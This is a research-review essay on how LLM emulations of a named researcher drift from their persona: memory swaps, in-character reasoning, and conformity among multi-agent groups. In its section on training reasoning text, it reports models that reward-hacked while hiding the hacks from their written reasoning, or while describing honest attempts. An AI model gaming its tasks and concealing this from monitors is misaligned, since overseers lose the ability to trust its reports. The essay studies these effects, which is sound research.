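*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what a long history does to a persona. The researchers put fifty agents in a world with a public feed, private messages and group channels, and gave them no task. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers ran the same world ten times from the same start to separate stable patterns from accidents. At set points over 65 hours, they tested a frozen copy of every agent.

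In a separate world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave its memories to 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also paired the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memories. They used 40 tasks to take 105 measures of each agent's behavior and personality, and from these calculated its distance from the average ordinary agent. A distance of 1 is the furthest the authoritarian agent ever got from that average.

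| Persona prompt | Memories | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The authoritarian memories alone moved an ordinary agent 59% of the way from the first row to the last:

$$\frac{0.604 - 0.187}{0.898 - 0.187} \approx 0.59$$

The authoritarian persona alone moved it 53% of the way. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%. Memories had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the difference is small and its practical importance is doubtful.

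The second row matters most for an emulated researcher. That agent had its full persona description in the prompt, but with an ordinary agent's memories it lost 47% of what had set it apart. So supplying Okkonen's description at every step may not be enough to preserve her if the default assistant's habits get into the emulation's notes. The last row is more encouraging because the authoritarian agent, with its own memories, remained far from the others at every test. A strong persona can therefore last for days when the agent's memories are consistent with it.

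The experiment used only one donor, though, and its persona was extreme. An authoritarian probably writes authoritarian notes about almost anything, whereas a careful researcher's notes might read much like anyone else's and transfer less of her persona. All the swaps also used the same model and world. Distance from the average agent measures how unusual an agent has become but not in which direction, although the swapped agents did lie between the two groups in a plot.

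Alisch and colleagues also swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, then restarted the authoritarian's world. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by then. An ordinary agent given its memories and history also did nothing for 24 hours, and in all 45 of its turns its reasoning resembled the authoritarian's more than its own. Another swap, between Leonard and a second ordinary agent, changed whom a third agent, Mary, wrote to. Without the swap, she sent Leonard 574 messages. After it, she sent none to the agent with Leonard's persona and 30 to the agent with his memories and history.

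These live swaps are weaker evidence about memory than the tests on frozen copies, because the conversation history moved too and might explain much of the change by itself. But in a real run, memory and conversation history would normally accumulate together.

### What the memories contain

Whether memory helps an agent stay in character thus depends on what the agent writes in it. Notes that record Okkonen's reasons and doubts should reinforce the description of her. A log of completed tasks in the assistant's voice would probably weaken it, and the agent could draw conclusions about who she is from that log during reflection.

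*Elder-Sim* (2026), which simulates elderly people, found that persistent memory alone barely improved the consistency of their personalities. A structured description of how each person thinks helped most. *E2SIM* (2026) holds a character's stable traits fixed while goals, plans and knowledge change over 60 simulated days. Fixing the traits would stop an emulation from editing Okkonen's profile, but the swap experiment suggests that memories can outweigh a profile even when it is unchanged.

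Accurate memories can also do harm when they influence the wrong decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, then gave them tasks where those preferences did not apply. The agents chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. Inside the models, the memories acted in the same direction as explicit instructions. An emulation that remembers Okkonen's impatience with long meetings might therefore cut an experiment short when the real Okkonen would not.

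### Testing a simulated person after a long run

The obvious test is to simulate a real person, let the simulation work for days, and then ask it the original questions again. None of the studies found so far does all of this. Alisch and colleagues came close. Some of their worlds used personas built from the real respondents in *Twin-2K-500*, but they did not compare the agents with those people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses people's earlier survey answers to predict their later ones, but the simulations do no work in between.

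Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a long-run check in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*. They filmed a shared office for a week and simulated eight-hour days for five of its occupants, using agents with short-term and long-term memories. They then compared how the real and simulated people divided their time between six activities, such as using a computer or talking. Their measure of the difference is 0 when the two patterns are identical.

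| Information about the person | Difference from the real person |
|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | 0.21 |
| A description by the person | 0.24 |
| A description based on the recordings | 0.19 |
| Two real days as examples | 0.22 |
| Statistics of the person's activities | 0.01 |

A detailed persona did little better than a name. The statistics did far better, partly because they came from the same recordings used for scoring. But they produced unrealistic days, with more than twice as many changes of activity as real ones. The simulated people also varied less from day to day than the real people did. Cheng and colleagues had only five subjects and did not track whether fidelity fell during the day. Still, if a persona barely affects when someone takes a break, it may not affect when an emulated researcher stops an experiment.

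A laboratory could run the missing test on its own emulation. Let *A* be the share of questions on which two sets of answers agree. At step *t*, the laboratory would calculate

$$S_t = A(\text{emulation}_t,\ \text{Okkonen}) - A(\text{emulation}_t,\ \text{plain model})$$

In the study of 1,052 people, the equivalent figure was about +10 percentage points with interviews and surveys and −14 with demographics alone. Reversion would lower this figure during the run. Some questions should be real research decisions, since results from the economic games suggest that opinions are easier to simulate than decisions. Okkonen should also answer twice, with the same interval as between the emulation's two tests, to show how much her own answers vary. She may have learned something in the meantime, and models estimate the amount of such change poorly. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative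 Agents* (2026), models that rated a long record of experiences got the direction of psychological change right but not its size.

Swapping memories would help locate the cause of any decline. The laboratory could give the emulation's late memories to a fresh copy that otherwise has only Okkonen's description, and compare it with a copy that has the description alone. If the copy with the memories answers less like Okkonen, the memories are making the emulation drift from her, and the laboratory should restore an earlier version of them.

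## Whether the persona reaches the model's reasoning

Many agents now run on reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought before each answer or tool call. When the model emulates a researcher, it might write this text in character, or it might write as the default assistant planning how to play the character. Training can make the reasoning sound more like the character, but no study found so far shows that the model then makes the decisions the character would make.

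### Two traces of one decision

Suppose Okkonen's emulation has to decide what to do with a deception detector that scored 91% on a benchmark. Here are two invented traces, each with the reply it might lead to.

| Reasoning | Trace | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| In character | 91% on what? Every prompt in the set is long. If the detector is reading length, a ten-word lie gets past it. Write twenty short lies and run those first. | "Not scaling yet. Testing short inputs." |
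| Assistant planning | The user wants a decision about the detector. I'm playing Dr. Okkonen, who is terse and distrusts averages. 91% is strong, so the sensible next step is a larger run. I should put this in her voice and add a doubt about the average. | "Scaling up. Don't trust the average, though." |

Both replies sound like Okkonen, but only the in-character trace leads to the experiment she would run. In the planning trace, her distrust of averages affects the wording but not the plan.

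Whether the persona reaches the reasoning hardly matters in a conversation, because the user only wanted the reply. It matters more in research, where the model picks its experiments while reasoning and each choice determines what evidence it gets next. An agent that takes hundreds of steps per user message also writes very few replies, so its persona has little chance to appear outside the reasoning.

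The reasoning traces may also affect drift. If the scaffold keeps them in the context, a run whose replies are all in Okkonen's voice could still contain far more text in the assistant's voice. That text might weaken the persona, just as earlier replies in Okkonen's voice may help preserve it, but nobody has tested this.

### What reasoning does to role-play

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, had 17 models play characters with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four of six benchmarks and raise them on the other two. Models built for reasoning, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally did poorly too.

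To find out why, the researchers examined 50 cases from each benchmark in which reasoning had made a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, do worse. They describe two failures, attention diversion and style drift. In attention diversion, the model neglects its role because it has to reason at the same time. In style drift, the reasoning's formal, orderly style carries over into a reply that should be vivid. This diagnosis is tentative because it rests on one small model's failures.

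Style drift can't explain all of the losses. One of the four benchmarks, CroSS-MR, consists of multiple-choice questions about why a character did something, and a formal manner doesn't lower scores there. In an emulated researcher, worse scores on motives are also more worrying than a stiff tone. However, reasoning helped on InCharacter, which assesses a character's personality through interviews, and the models are now nearly two years old.

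### Training a model to think in character

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, tried to correct both failures. They trained Llama 3 8B on examples written by a larger reasoning model. The examples covered 95 characters from films and television.

Their first step, role identity activation, is meant to prevent attention diversion. The large model receives a template that opens with "I am" and the character's name. It then works through what the character feels, what their experience suggests, what they want and what they plan to reply. The small model learns to reproduce the results by minimizing

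$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIA}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where *x* is the original instruction, *y* the trace and reply together, and *π* the probability that the small model assigns to them. The template is not part of *x*, so the small model has to learn to reason this way without being prompted.

The other step, reasoning style optimization, addresses style drift. The large model writes traces for analytical scenes and for emotional ones, each in a style that suits the scene (*y*<sup>+</sup>) and in one that doesn't (*y*<sup>−</sup>). The small model then learns to prefer the suitable style:

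$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\pi(y^+ \mid x) - \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The function *σ* converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the suitable trace becomes more probable than the unsuitable one.

The table gives average scores on two role-play benchmarks. CharacterBench rates written replies on qualities such as consistent behavior, and SocialBench mostly uses multiple-choice questions.

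| Training and reasoning | CharacterBench | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 3.19 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary reasoning traces | 3.57 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary traces, reasoning suppressed in the test | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| Ordinary traces, longer reasoning forced in the test | 3.05 | 61.5 |
| Role-aware traces | 3.69 | 65.4 |

The role-aware model did best on both. On CharacterBench, it scored 0.50 points higher than the model trained on dialogue alone, but training on ordinary traces was enough to gain 0.38 points. The model trained on ordinary traces kept most of that gain when it answered without reasoning, so the small model seems to have benefited more from imitating a larger model's replies than from reasoning before it answered. Tang and colleagues did not report the role-aware model's scores without reasoning, which would have shown whether thinking in character helps while the model is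 answering.

On SocialBench, the 4.3-point gain over ordinary traces comes entirely from three measures of how characters behave in groups. Changes on the other six measures cancel out, with small gains in knowledge and style and an 8.6-point loss in understanding situations. The results tables probably contain at least one error, because a competing method, Neeko, has exactly the same 13 CharacterBench scores as the dialogue-only model.

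Forcing the model to reason for longer reduced the consistency of its characters' behavior from 3.91 to 2.61. This fits the idea that a model loses the role as it reasons, and it is a bad sign for research, which needs long reasoning. But the researchers lengthened the traces by inserting words such as "wait" whenever the model was about to stop, and these insertions may themselves have reduced consistency.

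GPT-4o also rated how closely the reasoning traces followed the character on a five-point scale. The average rose from 3.54 with ordinary training to 3.83 with role-aware training. In the published examples, role-aware training changed the model's pronouns more than its point of view. When playing a rude shopkeeper, the ordinary model begins its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking the boss". The role-aware model begins with "I am the Baozi Shop Owner", but then notes that it should consider its traits. When playing Cooper, an astronaut, it reminds itself to "stay in character". Its reply as Cooper then mostly repeats his earlier lines and mentions, unprompted, the one subject he is supposed to avoid according to his profile.

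### Scoring a character's thoughts

Later work trains the character's thoughts separately. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into the character's first-person thoughts and the model's third-person thoughts about how to portray the character. Its training raised Qwen3-32B's score by 30.26 points on one role-play benchmark and 14.97 on another, but these gains don't show how much the division contributed. *Character-R1* (2026) instead uses criteria that software can verify to reward a model for role-aware reasoning.

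A judge model can assess whether a trace sounds like a character, but not whether the character would have thought it. *Guess What I am Thinking* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this by comparing generated thoughts with the inner monologues that novelists wrote for the same characters. A laboratory could make a similar comparison for Okkonen if she kept a notebook or recorded herself thinking aloud, but her published papers would be a poor substitute.

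No study found so far scores reasoning traces for persona over a long conversation. In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) found that adding reasoning traces alone did not help models cope with unfamiliar users, unfamiliar characters or longer dialogues. Their longer dialogues had eight turns, and they scored the replies, not the traces. The closest to a long test is the 45-turn memory swap by Alisch and colleagues, which shows that a persona can reach the model's reasoning and stay there for some time, but not how fast it would fade.

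### The actor objection

It is tempting to conclude from a planning trace that the emulation is only a surface, with the default assistant doing the research and Okkonen's manner added at the end. The objection is that actors plan in their own voices too. An actor can think about a character in the third person all evening and still do what the character would do. A third invented trace shows how this might work:

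> I'm playing Okkonen. She would first ask which inputs the average hides. All the prompts are long, so she would start by testing short ones.

This reasoning is out of character but arrives at her experiment. It may be more reliable than an imitation of her inner voice, because the model reasons explicitly about what she would do and can check the answer against her papers. Du and colleagues deliberately keep a layer of out-of-character reasoning, and *ActorMind* (2026) bases a system for spoken role-play on how stage actors work.

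The comparison with actors has limits. A stage actor has a script, while the model has to work out Okkonen's next move itself, and the models that Gu and colleagues tested rarely carried over a researcher's way of thinking. The model also has to notice that there is a decision to make. Okkonen always reads the raw data first, so she might see that every prompt is long. An assistant that reads only the summary never asks what she would think of the prompts. Asking what she would do helps the model choose among the options it has thought of, but it doesn't supply options that only she would think of.

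The assistant's own preferences can also leak into the part, as they seemed to in the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues.

The two readings can be stated more exactly. Let *p* be the persona description, *x* the situation, *r* a reasoning trace and *a* the decision. Then

$$P(a \mid p, x) = \sum_r P(r \mid p, x)\, P(a \mid p, x, r)$$

The persona can affect the decision through the traces the model tends to write (the first factor) or through what the model does after a given trace (the second). An out-of-character trace doesn't prove that Okkonen's description had no effect. To find out whether it did, a laboratory would have to look at the decisions, preferably ones she made but never published.

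| Test | Result if the persona is only a surface | Result if the model acts well |
|---|---|---|
| Compare decisions after planning traces with Okkonen's own | They match hers no more often than the plain model's do | They match hers much more often |
| Start the trace in her voice, stopping before any decision | The match improves, if the planning voice was the obstacle | The match hardly changes |
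| Record choices the model never discusses, such as which file it opens first | They resemble the plain model's | They resemble hers |

The last test is the hardest for an actor to pass and probably the most informative. A laboratory could also measure the share of reasoning traces in which the emulation considers what Okkonen would do. If that share and the emulation's agreement with her both fall over a thousand steps, the emulation was probably relying on its planning to stay in role. An auditor could then read the traces for early warning of drift.

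### Training the text without training the thinking

A laboratory that dislikes planning traces might train its emulation to reason in Okkonen's voice. But nobody has a transcript of her thoughts, so a model would have to write the training examples. Du and colleagues created their examples by reverse engineering. In the prompt from *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), for example, a model receives a character's finished reply and has to reconstruct the thoughts that led to it.

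Such a trace justifies a decision that was already fixed. Like a published paper, it leaves out the wrong turns and rejected experiments. A model trained on these traces could learn to write plausible thoughts in her voice while still deciding as the assistant would.

Training can make a model's written reasoning diverge from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (gaming the test instead of doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept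 mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

This was one experimental run, and at the end the model still acknowledged almost two thirds of its hacks. Penalizing certain words is also different from training on examples in a character's voice. But a developer who penalized phrases such as "I'm playing Okkonen" would apply much the same pressure, and the model might keep acting but stop mentioning it in its traces.

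A model's stated reasoning can separate from its behavior without any penalty on particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained under a penalty for departing from their original behavior learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve them. The models may have kept their familiar reasoning because it was an easy way to stay close to the original model. An emulated researcher that received further training could likewise keep Okkonen's style of reasoning after its decisions had changed.

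*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on persona training. It found that models trained to reason in the voices of various personas also revealed less in their reasoning about other things they were doing. A laboratory that used such training could therefore end up with an emulation that is no more like Okkonen and traces that are less useful for checking the likeness. Without the training, a planning trace at least shows whether the persona or the underlying model is doing the planning.

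The laboratory could edit the in-character reasoning to check whether it controls the decision. Suppose the emulation reasons that it should test short inputs. The laboratory would replace that passage with one in the same voice that favors a different experiment, such as a test in another language, and let the model continue. If the model still tests short inputs, the written reasoning probably didn't determine the choice. If it switches, the written reasoning does affect the decision, and the laboratory can then ask whether Okkonen would have reasoned that way. Activation readings might also help, provided the laboratory had found a direction in the activations that distinguishes her from the assistant.

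## Simulated researchers working in groups

Many AI research systems use several agents with different personas, such as a proposer, a critic and specialists in various fields, in the hope that each will notice what the others miss. That benefit disappears if the agents all make the same judgments. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw in an experiment. All five will miss it about 3% of the time if their judgments are independent, but 50% of the time if their judgments are always the same. When they all miss it, their unanimous approval makes the experiment look sounder than it is.

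Agents that talk to each other tend to become more agreeable, and some take over a partner's role. But groups that never communicate also produce similar ideas, so some of the similarity probably comes from the model they share.

Teams of agents can still do useful work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes the Virtual Lab, in which a "principal investigator" agent leads a team of specialist agents under human supervision. The team designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. According to *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), experiments confirmed that two of them bind better to recent variants. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that ideas from VirSci, a system that simulates a scientific community, scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. Neither result shows whether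 the specialists still thought differently from one another by the end.

### Twenty turns without a human

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping had pairs of agents debate 20 topics, such as zoos and free college, for 20 turns each. One agent's system prompt gave reasons to support a position, and the other's gave reasons to oppose it. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play, which covered 17 pairings of seven models. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the conversations ended.

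An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. In self-play, each model's conversations tended toward their own region, whatever the topic, even when neither agent had a side to defend. The regions partly reflect conversational style. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 kept arguing.

The regions overlap more than the word "attractor" suggests. Ko and Geiping measure separation by dividing the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own endings. For model *A* and rival *B*, this equals

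$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where *W* is a model's spread and *μ* its average ending. They interpret a score above 1 as separation, but the formula can't give less than 1, and two models with identical sets of endings would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. A separate test did find that endings clustered by model more than chance would explain, though only weakly.

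The paper does not say how often conversations converge. It does cite an Anthropic figure for one model, Claude Opus 4, which moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols in over 90% of its conversations with itself.

For mixed play, the researchers calculated how much closer two models ended up than they had in self-play:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B \rVert}$$

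Here *m* is a model's ending in mixed play and *s* is its ending in self-play. The average was 23.6%, ranging from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash to 68.0% for two small GPT models. Some of this closeness is expected, because the two mixed-play endings come from the same conversation and the two self-play endings come from different ones. Sharing a conversation can make two speakers sound alike for a short time without making them more alike in a lasting way.

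Between the first and last three turns, a judge model's score for agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the share of rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted toward neutral opinions whichever side they were on, but Grok kept its stance. An emulation of Okkonen assigned to oppose a plan might similarly soften within 20 turns.

Ko and Geiping mention two explanations for what happens when no human takes part. One is that each model replies slightly more warmly than its partner did. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would grow almost sevenfold in 20 turns. The other is that a model with no human to respond to settles into the character that training reinforced most. Both explanations come from earlier writers, and the experiment tested neither, since it included no conversations with humans. The results give little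 support to the idea that models amplify each other's opinions. Without assigned sides, each model's opinion settled at its own level instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

An emulated research group would have one advantage over these debaters, because its experiments would keep producing results that none of the agents wrote. It is unknown whether those results can interrupt the drift as well as a human could.

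### Conformity and impersonation

The best-known early study of personas in groups is *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, by Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 agents national personas and put them in groups of five to discuss international relations, telling some groups to collaborate and others to debate and defend their views. Each agent answered the same survey question privately before and after the discussion.

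| | Collaboration | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Lone dissenters who changed their answer | 51% | 46% |
| Agents who changed their answer although all five had agreed | 13% | 15% |
| Final answers that nobody had given before | 1.64% | 1.1% |
| Messages in which an agent claimed another nationality | 0.5% | 0.018% |

The agents conformed to their groups. Lone dissenters changed their answers about three times as often as agents in unanimous groups, and in the debates, 88% of the dissenters who changed adopted the group's answer. Some agents changed their position before anyone had spoken, after learning only who else was taking part. Impersonation was rarer, but in one debate the Spanish agent began a message "As the French agent".

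The paper's figures mostly contradict its abstract, which reports that encouraging debate made personas less stable, a claim Ko and Geiping repeat. Debate reduced impersonation and invented answers, and its effect on changes of opinion was small and inconsistent. The study therefore doesn't give laboratories good reason to avoid debate.

Later work confirms that agents conform. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that how much they conform depends on the model, the length of the interaction and the size of the majority, and that more developed personas may reduce conformity.

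In some settings, agents take over another agent's role far more often than the 2024 figures suggested. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Depending on the model and setting, an agent adopted its partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations. A customer might start talking like the hotel, for instance, and accept a package that suited the hotel better. The switch typically began around the eighth turn. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so checking only whether the task was finished would have missed the problem.

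Reasoning helped little, with rates of 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for others. Requiring each message to state the agent's role reduced the rate to 9%. That test left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rates, so the true improvement is smaller than it appears. Stating the role would still be an easy precaution for a group of emulated researchers, but an emulation could keep starting every message with "I am the critic" after it has stopped criticizing.

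### Whether larger models drift more

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists had designed to make strangers feel close. After every 12 questions, the models filled in 14 questionnaires covering 40 traits. The smallest Llama 3.1 model showed no significant change on 23 traits, compared with 6 for the middle-sized model and 7 for the largest. Small Qwen and Mixtral models were also steadier than larger ones.

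These models had no assigned persona. The small ones seemed stable partly because they declined personal questions by saying they were AIs, while the large ones invented life stories and then had to stay consistent with them. Assigning personas to the two models that drifted most had mixed results. GPT-4o kept 2 or 6 traits stable, depending on the type of persona, compared with 5 without one. The largest Llama model improved from 7 stable traits to between 10 and 16, but the persona tests used fewer conversations, which makes real changes harder to detect.

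More recent results show that larger models don't always drift more. In the hundred-round conversations with fictional characters, larger models kept their personas better. Shekkizhar and colleagues found low rates of role-taking in two small Llama models, at 11.5% and 9.1%, but the lowest average rate in GPT-5. They suspect that training matters more than size. A laboratory should test the model it intends to use instead of choosing one by size.

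### Groups that write research proposals

The most relevant study for research teams is Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Groups of role-playing agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, wrote over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

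The *λ<sub>i</sub>* are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals. The score acts as a count of distinct ideas: two unrelated proposals score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. The score agreed with human experts in 87% of comparisons.

| Group | Variety | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students, all equal | 8.08 | 7.88 |
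| Senior leader with junior collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 |
| No roles | 5.57 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 |

Teams of experts from different fields produced less varied proposals than teams with no assigned roles, even though mixing fields is the usual way to make a team diverse. The expert teams' neuroscience proposals kept combining multi-scale modeling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, perhaps because the same mix of specialists leads to the same combination of specialties. The expert teams scored slightly higher on quality, but the scores came from DeepSeek-V3 itself, so this advantage may not be real.

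Chen and colleagues blame authority for much of the lost variety, but groups with a leader were more varied than groups without roles. Their transcripts do show a lot of deference. In about 61% of sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on", and under 1% of these sessions contained phrases of open disagreement. However, the leaders in the published examples gave each collaborator a separate subject, which left little to disagree about.

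Over the rounds of a discussion, each group settled on a general direction while its proposals spread out somewhat around it. Separate groups, however, arrived at similar proposals. The groups had no contact, so the similarity probably came from the shared model, topic and role descriptions, though pressure to agree within each group may also have pushed it toward the idea the model produces most often.

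The range of ideas a group discusses seems to depend on both the model and how the group is organized. GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement tested. With DeepSeek-V3, discussions started with the most varied ideas when agents wrote down their own before seeing anyone else's. An emulated group could easily do the same. For example, Okkonen's emulation could commit to an experiment before reading her colleagues' suggestions.

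### Whether critics keep criticizing

An assigned critic can keep objecting without having much influence. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes autonomous research runs in which the critic raised 21 to 26 points per run and the agent adopted most of them. These changes improved the comparisons and measurements but never changed which research question the agent chose. An emulation of Okkonen acting as the critic might likewise make a project more rigorous but never stop a bad one.

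Groups can also fail to use accurate criticism. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang (2026) compared a team with a dedicated reviewer to a group of peers discussing math problems. The reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, more often than the peers' warnings, yet the peers solved more problems. The reviewer's comments went into a separate advice field, whereas the peers' criticism became part of the discussion that produced the answer.

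Some systems are designed to suppress criticism. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) switches its reviewer off during exploratory rounds. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), reviewers first write independently to reduce conformity, but the system then discards any comment that at least three of the other five reviewers oppose. This rule may remove many poor comments, but it would also remove Okkonen's objection whenever only she sees a problem.

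Interaction between reviewers can also help. *Adversarial Review* (2026) pairs a code reviewer with a critic who challenges the review until the two agree. The pair scored 5 percentage points higher than a system of four reviewers who did not interact. Code review may suit this approach because the reviewers can check claims against the code.

No study found so far follows a critic through hundreds of steps. A laboratory could do so by planting a known error in the group's work every 50 steps and recording whether the critic reports it and whether the group then corrects it. Counting objections alone would not show whether the critic had switched from pointing out serious flaws to pointing out minor ones.

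### Three reasons to agree

Suppose emulations of Okkonen and three colleagues start a project with different plans and end it with the same one. They may agree because they run on the same model, because they conform to each other, or because the evidence persuaded them. Only the last is clearly good for the research, and we can't tell from the final plan alone which of these happened.

A laboratory could separate these causes with a choice between two experiments, such as testing a deception detector on short inputs (*X*) or in another language (*Y*). Each trial starts with fresh copies of the emulations, and the emulations don't talk to each other.

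| Possible cause | What the laboratory varies | Sign of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Runs all four personas on one model, or each on a different model | They agree more often on one model |
| Conformity | Tells each persona that its colleagues chose *X*, or that they chose *Y*, at random and without reasons | It follows whichever choice it sees |
| Evidence | Shows a new result that favors *X*, or one that favors *Y*, without any opinions | It follows the result |

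For conformity, the size of the effect is

$$P(X \mid \text{colleagues chose } X) - P(X \mid \text{colleagues chose } Y)$$

and the effect of evidence is the same difference with results in place of colleagues. In an invented example, the emulations choose *X* 70% of the time when their colleagues supposedly did and 40% when they supposedly didn't, so conformity has an effect of 30 points. If a result moves them from 30% to 85%, evidence has an effect of 55 points. Because the laboratory assigns the messages at random, agents that change their answers for no reason, as some of Baltaji and colleagues' agents did in unanimous groups, don't distort the difference.

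Some deference is reasonable, since a good colleague's choice is some evidence. Real discussions also contain arguments, and a fluent but faulty one might persuade the emulations more than it should. To test this, the laboratory could add a condition in which the emulations read an argument with a known flaw. Memories can also carry influence, as the swaps among fifty agents showed, so the copies should start without notes from the group's earlier discussions.

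The right remedy would depend on the results. If the shared model is to blame, running the personas on different models would help. If the cause is conformity, it would help to have each agent write a first draft before seeing the others' work. If the agents are following the evidence, forcing them to disagree would make the research worse.

The real Okkonen and her colleagues should face the same choices as their emulations, separately and under the same conditions. If the real researchers also agree 80% of the time, the emulations haven't lost any diversity by agreeing that often. If the real researchers usually split and the emulations don't, the four emulations have fewer than four distinct points of view.

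## Telling drift from a change of mind

Evidence can persuade a group of emulated researchers to agree, and it can also change the mind of one working alone. Real researchers revise their views during a long project, so an emulation of Okkonen that held the same opinions at step 1,000 as at step 1 would probably be unfaithful to her too. To recognize drift, a laboratory has to know how much the same evidence would have changed her views, and it can't learn that by comparing the emulation with its earlier self.

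### What a before-and-after comparison mixes together

Suppose the laboratory asks how likely it is, in percent, that a deception detector works. Let *M*<sub>0</sub> and *M<sub>t</sub>* be the emulation's answers at the start and at step *t*, averaged over many repeats. Let *O*<sub>0</sub> be Okkonen's own answer at the start and *O<sub>t</sub>* the answer she would give after seeing the same evidence as the emulation. Then

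$$M_t - M_0 = \underbrace{(O_t - O_0)}_{\text{justified change}} + \underbrace{\big[(M_t - O_t) - (M_0 - O_0)\big]}_{\text{drift}}$$

Suppose the evidence would have moved Okkonen from 25% to 50%. The table shows three emulations that all start at 25%.

| Emulation's final answer | Total change | Justified change | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25% | 0 | 25 | −25 |

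The emulation that never changed its answer has drifted as far from her as the one that moved 50 points.

"Justified" here means faithful to Okkonen, not necessarily correct. If she would have stubbornly ignored a good result, a faithful emulation would ignore it too.

The emulation also chooses much of its own evidence. If it runs a standard benchmark where Okkonen would have tried short inputs, *O<sub>t</sub>* describes her reaction to evidence she would not have gathered. The emulation could react to every result as she would and still reach conclusions she would not have reached. A laboratory therefore has to compare the emulation's choice of experiments with hers, separately from comparing their reactions to the results.

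A single answer also contains noise. If *m<sub>t</sub>* = *M<sub>t</sub>* + *ε<sub>t</sub>* is one answer at step *t*, the observed change is

$$m_t - m_0 = \text{justified change} + \text{drift} + (\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_0)$$

### Persona agents that disagree with themselves

The noise can be large. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight kinds of persona agent, with ten personas of each kind. They asked ten questions about basic facts, such as year of birth and number of children, then repeated the questions at the end of the same 50-turn conversation and in a new conversation with no history. The table gives the share of answers that agreed.

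| Persona agent | Same conversation | New conversation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 |

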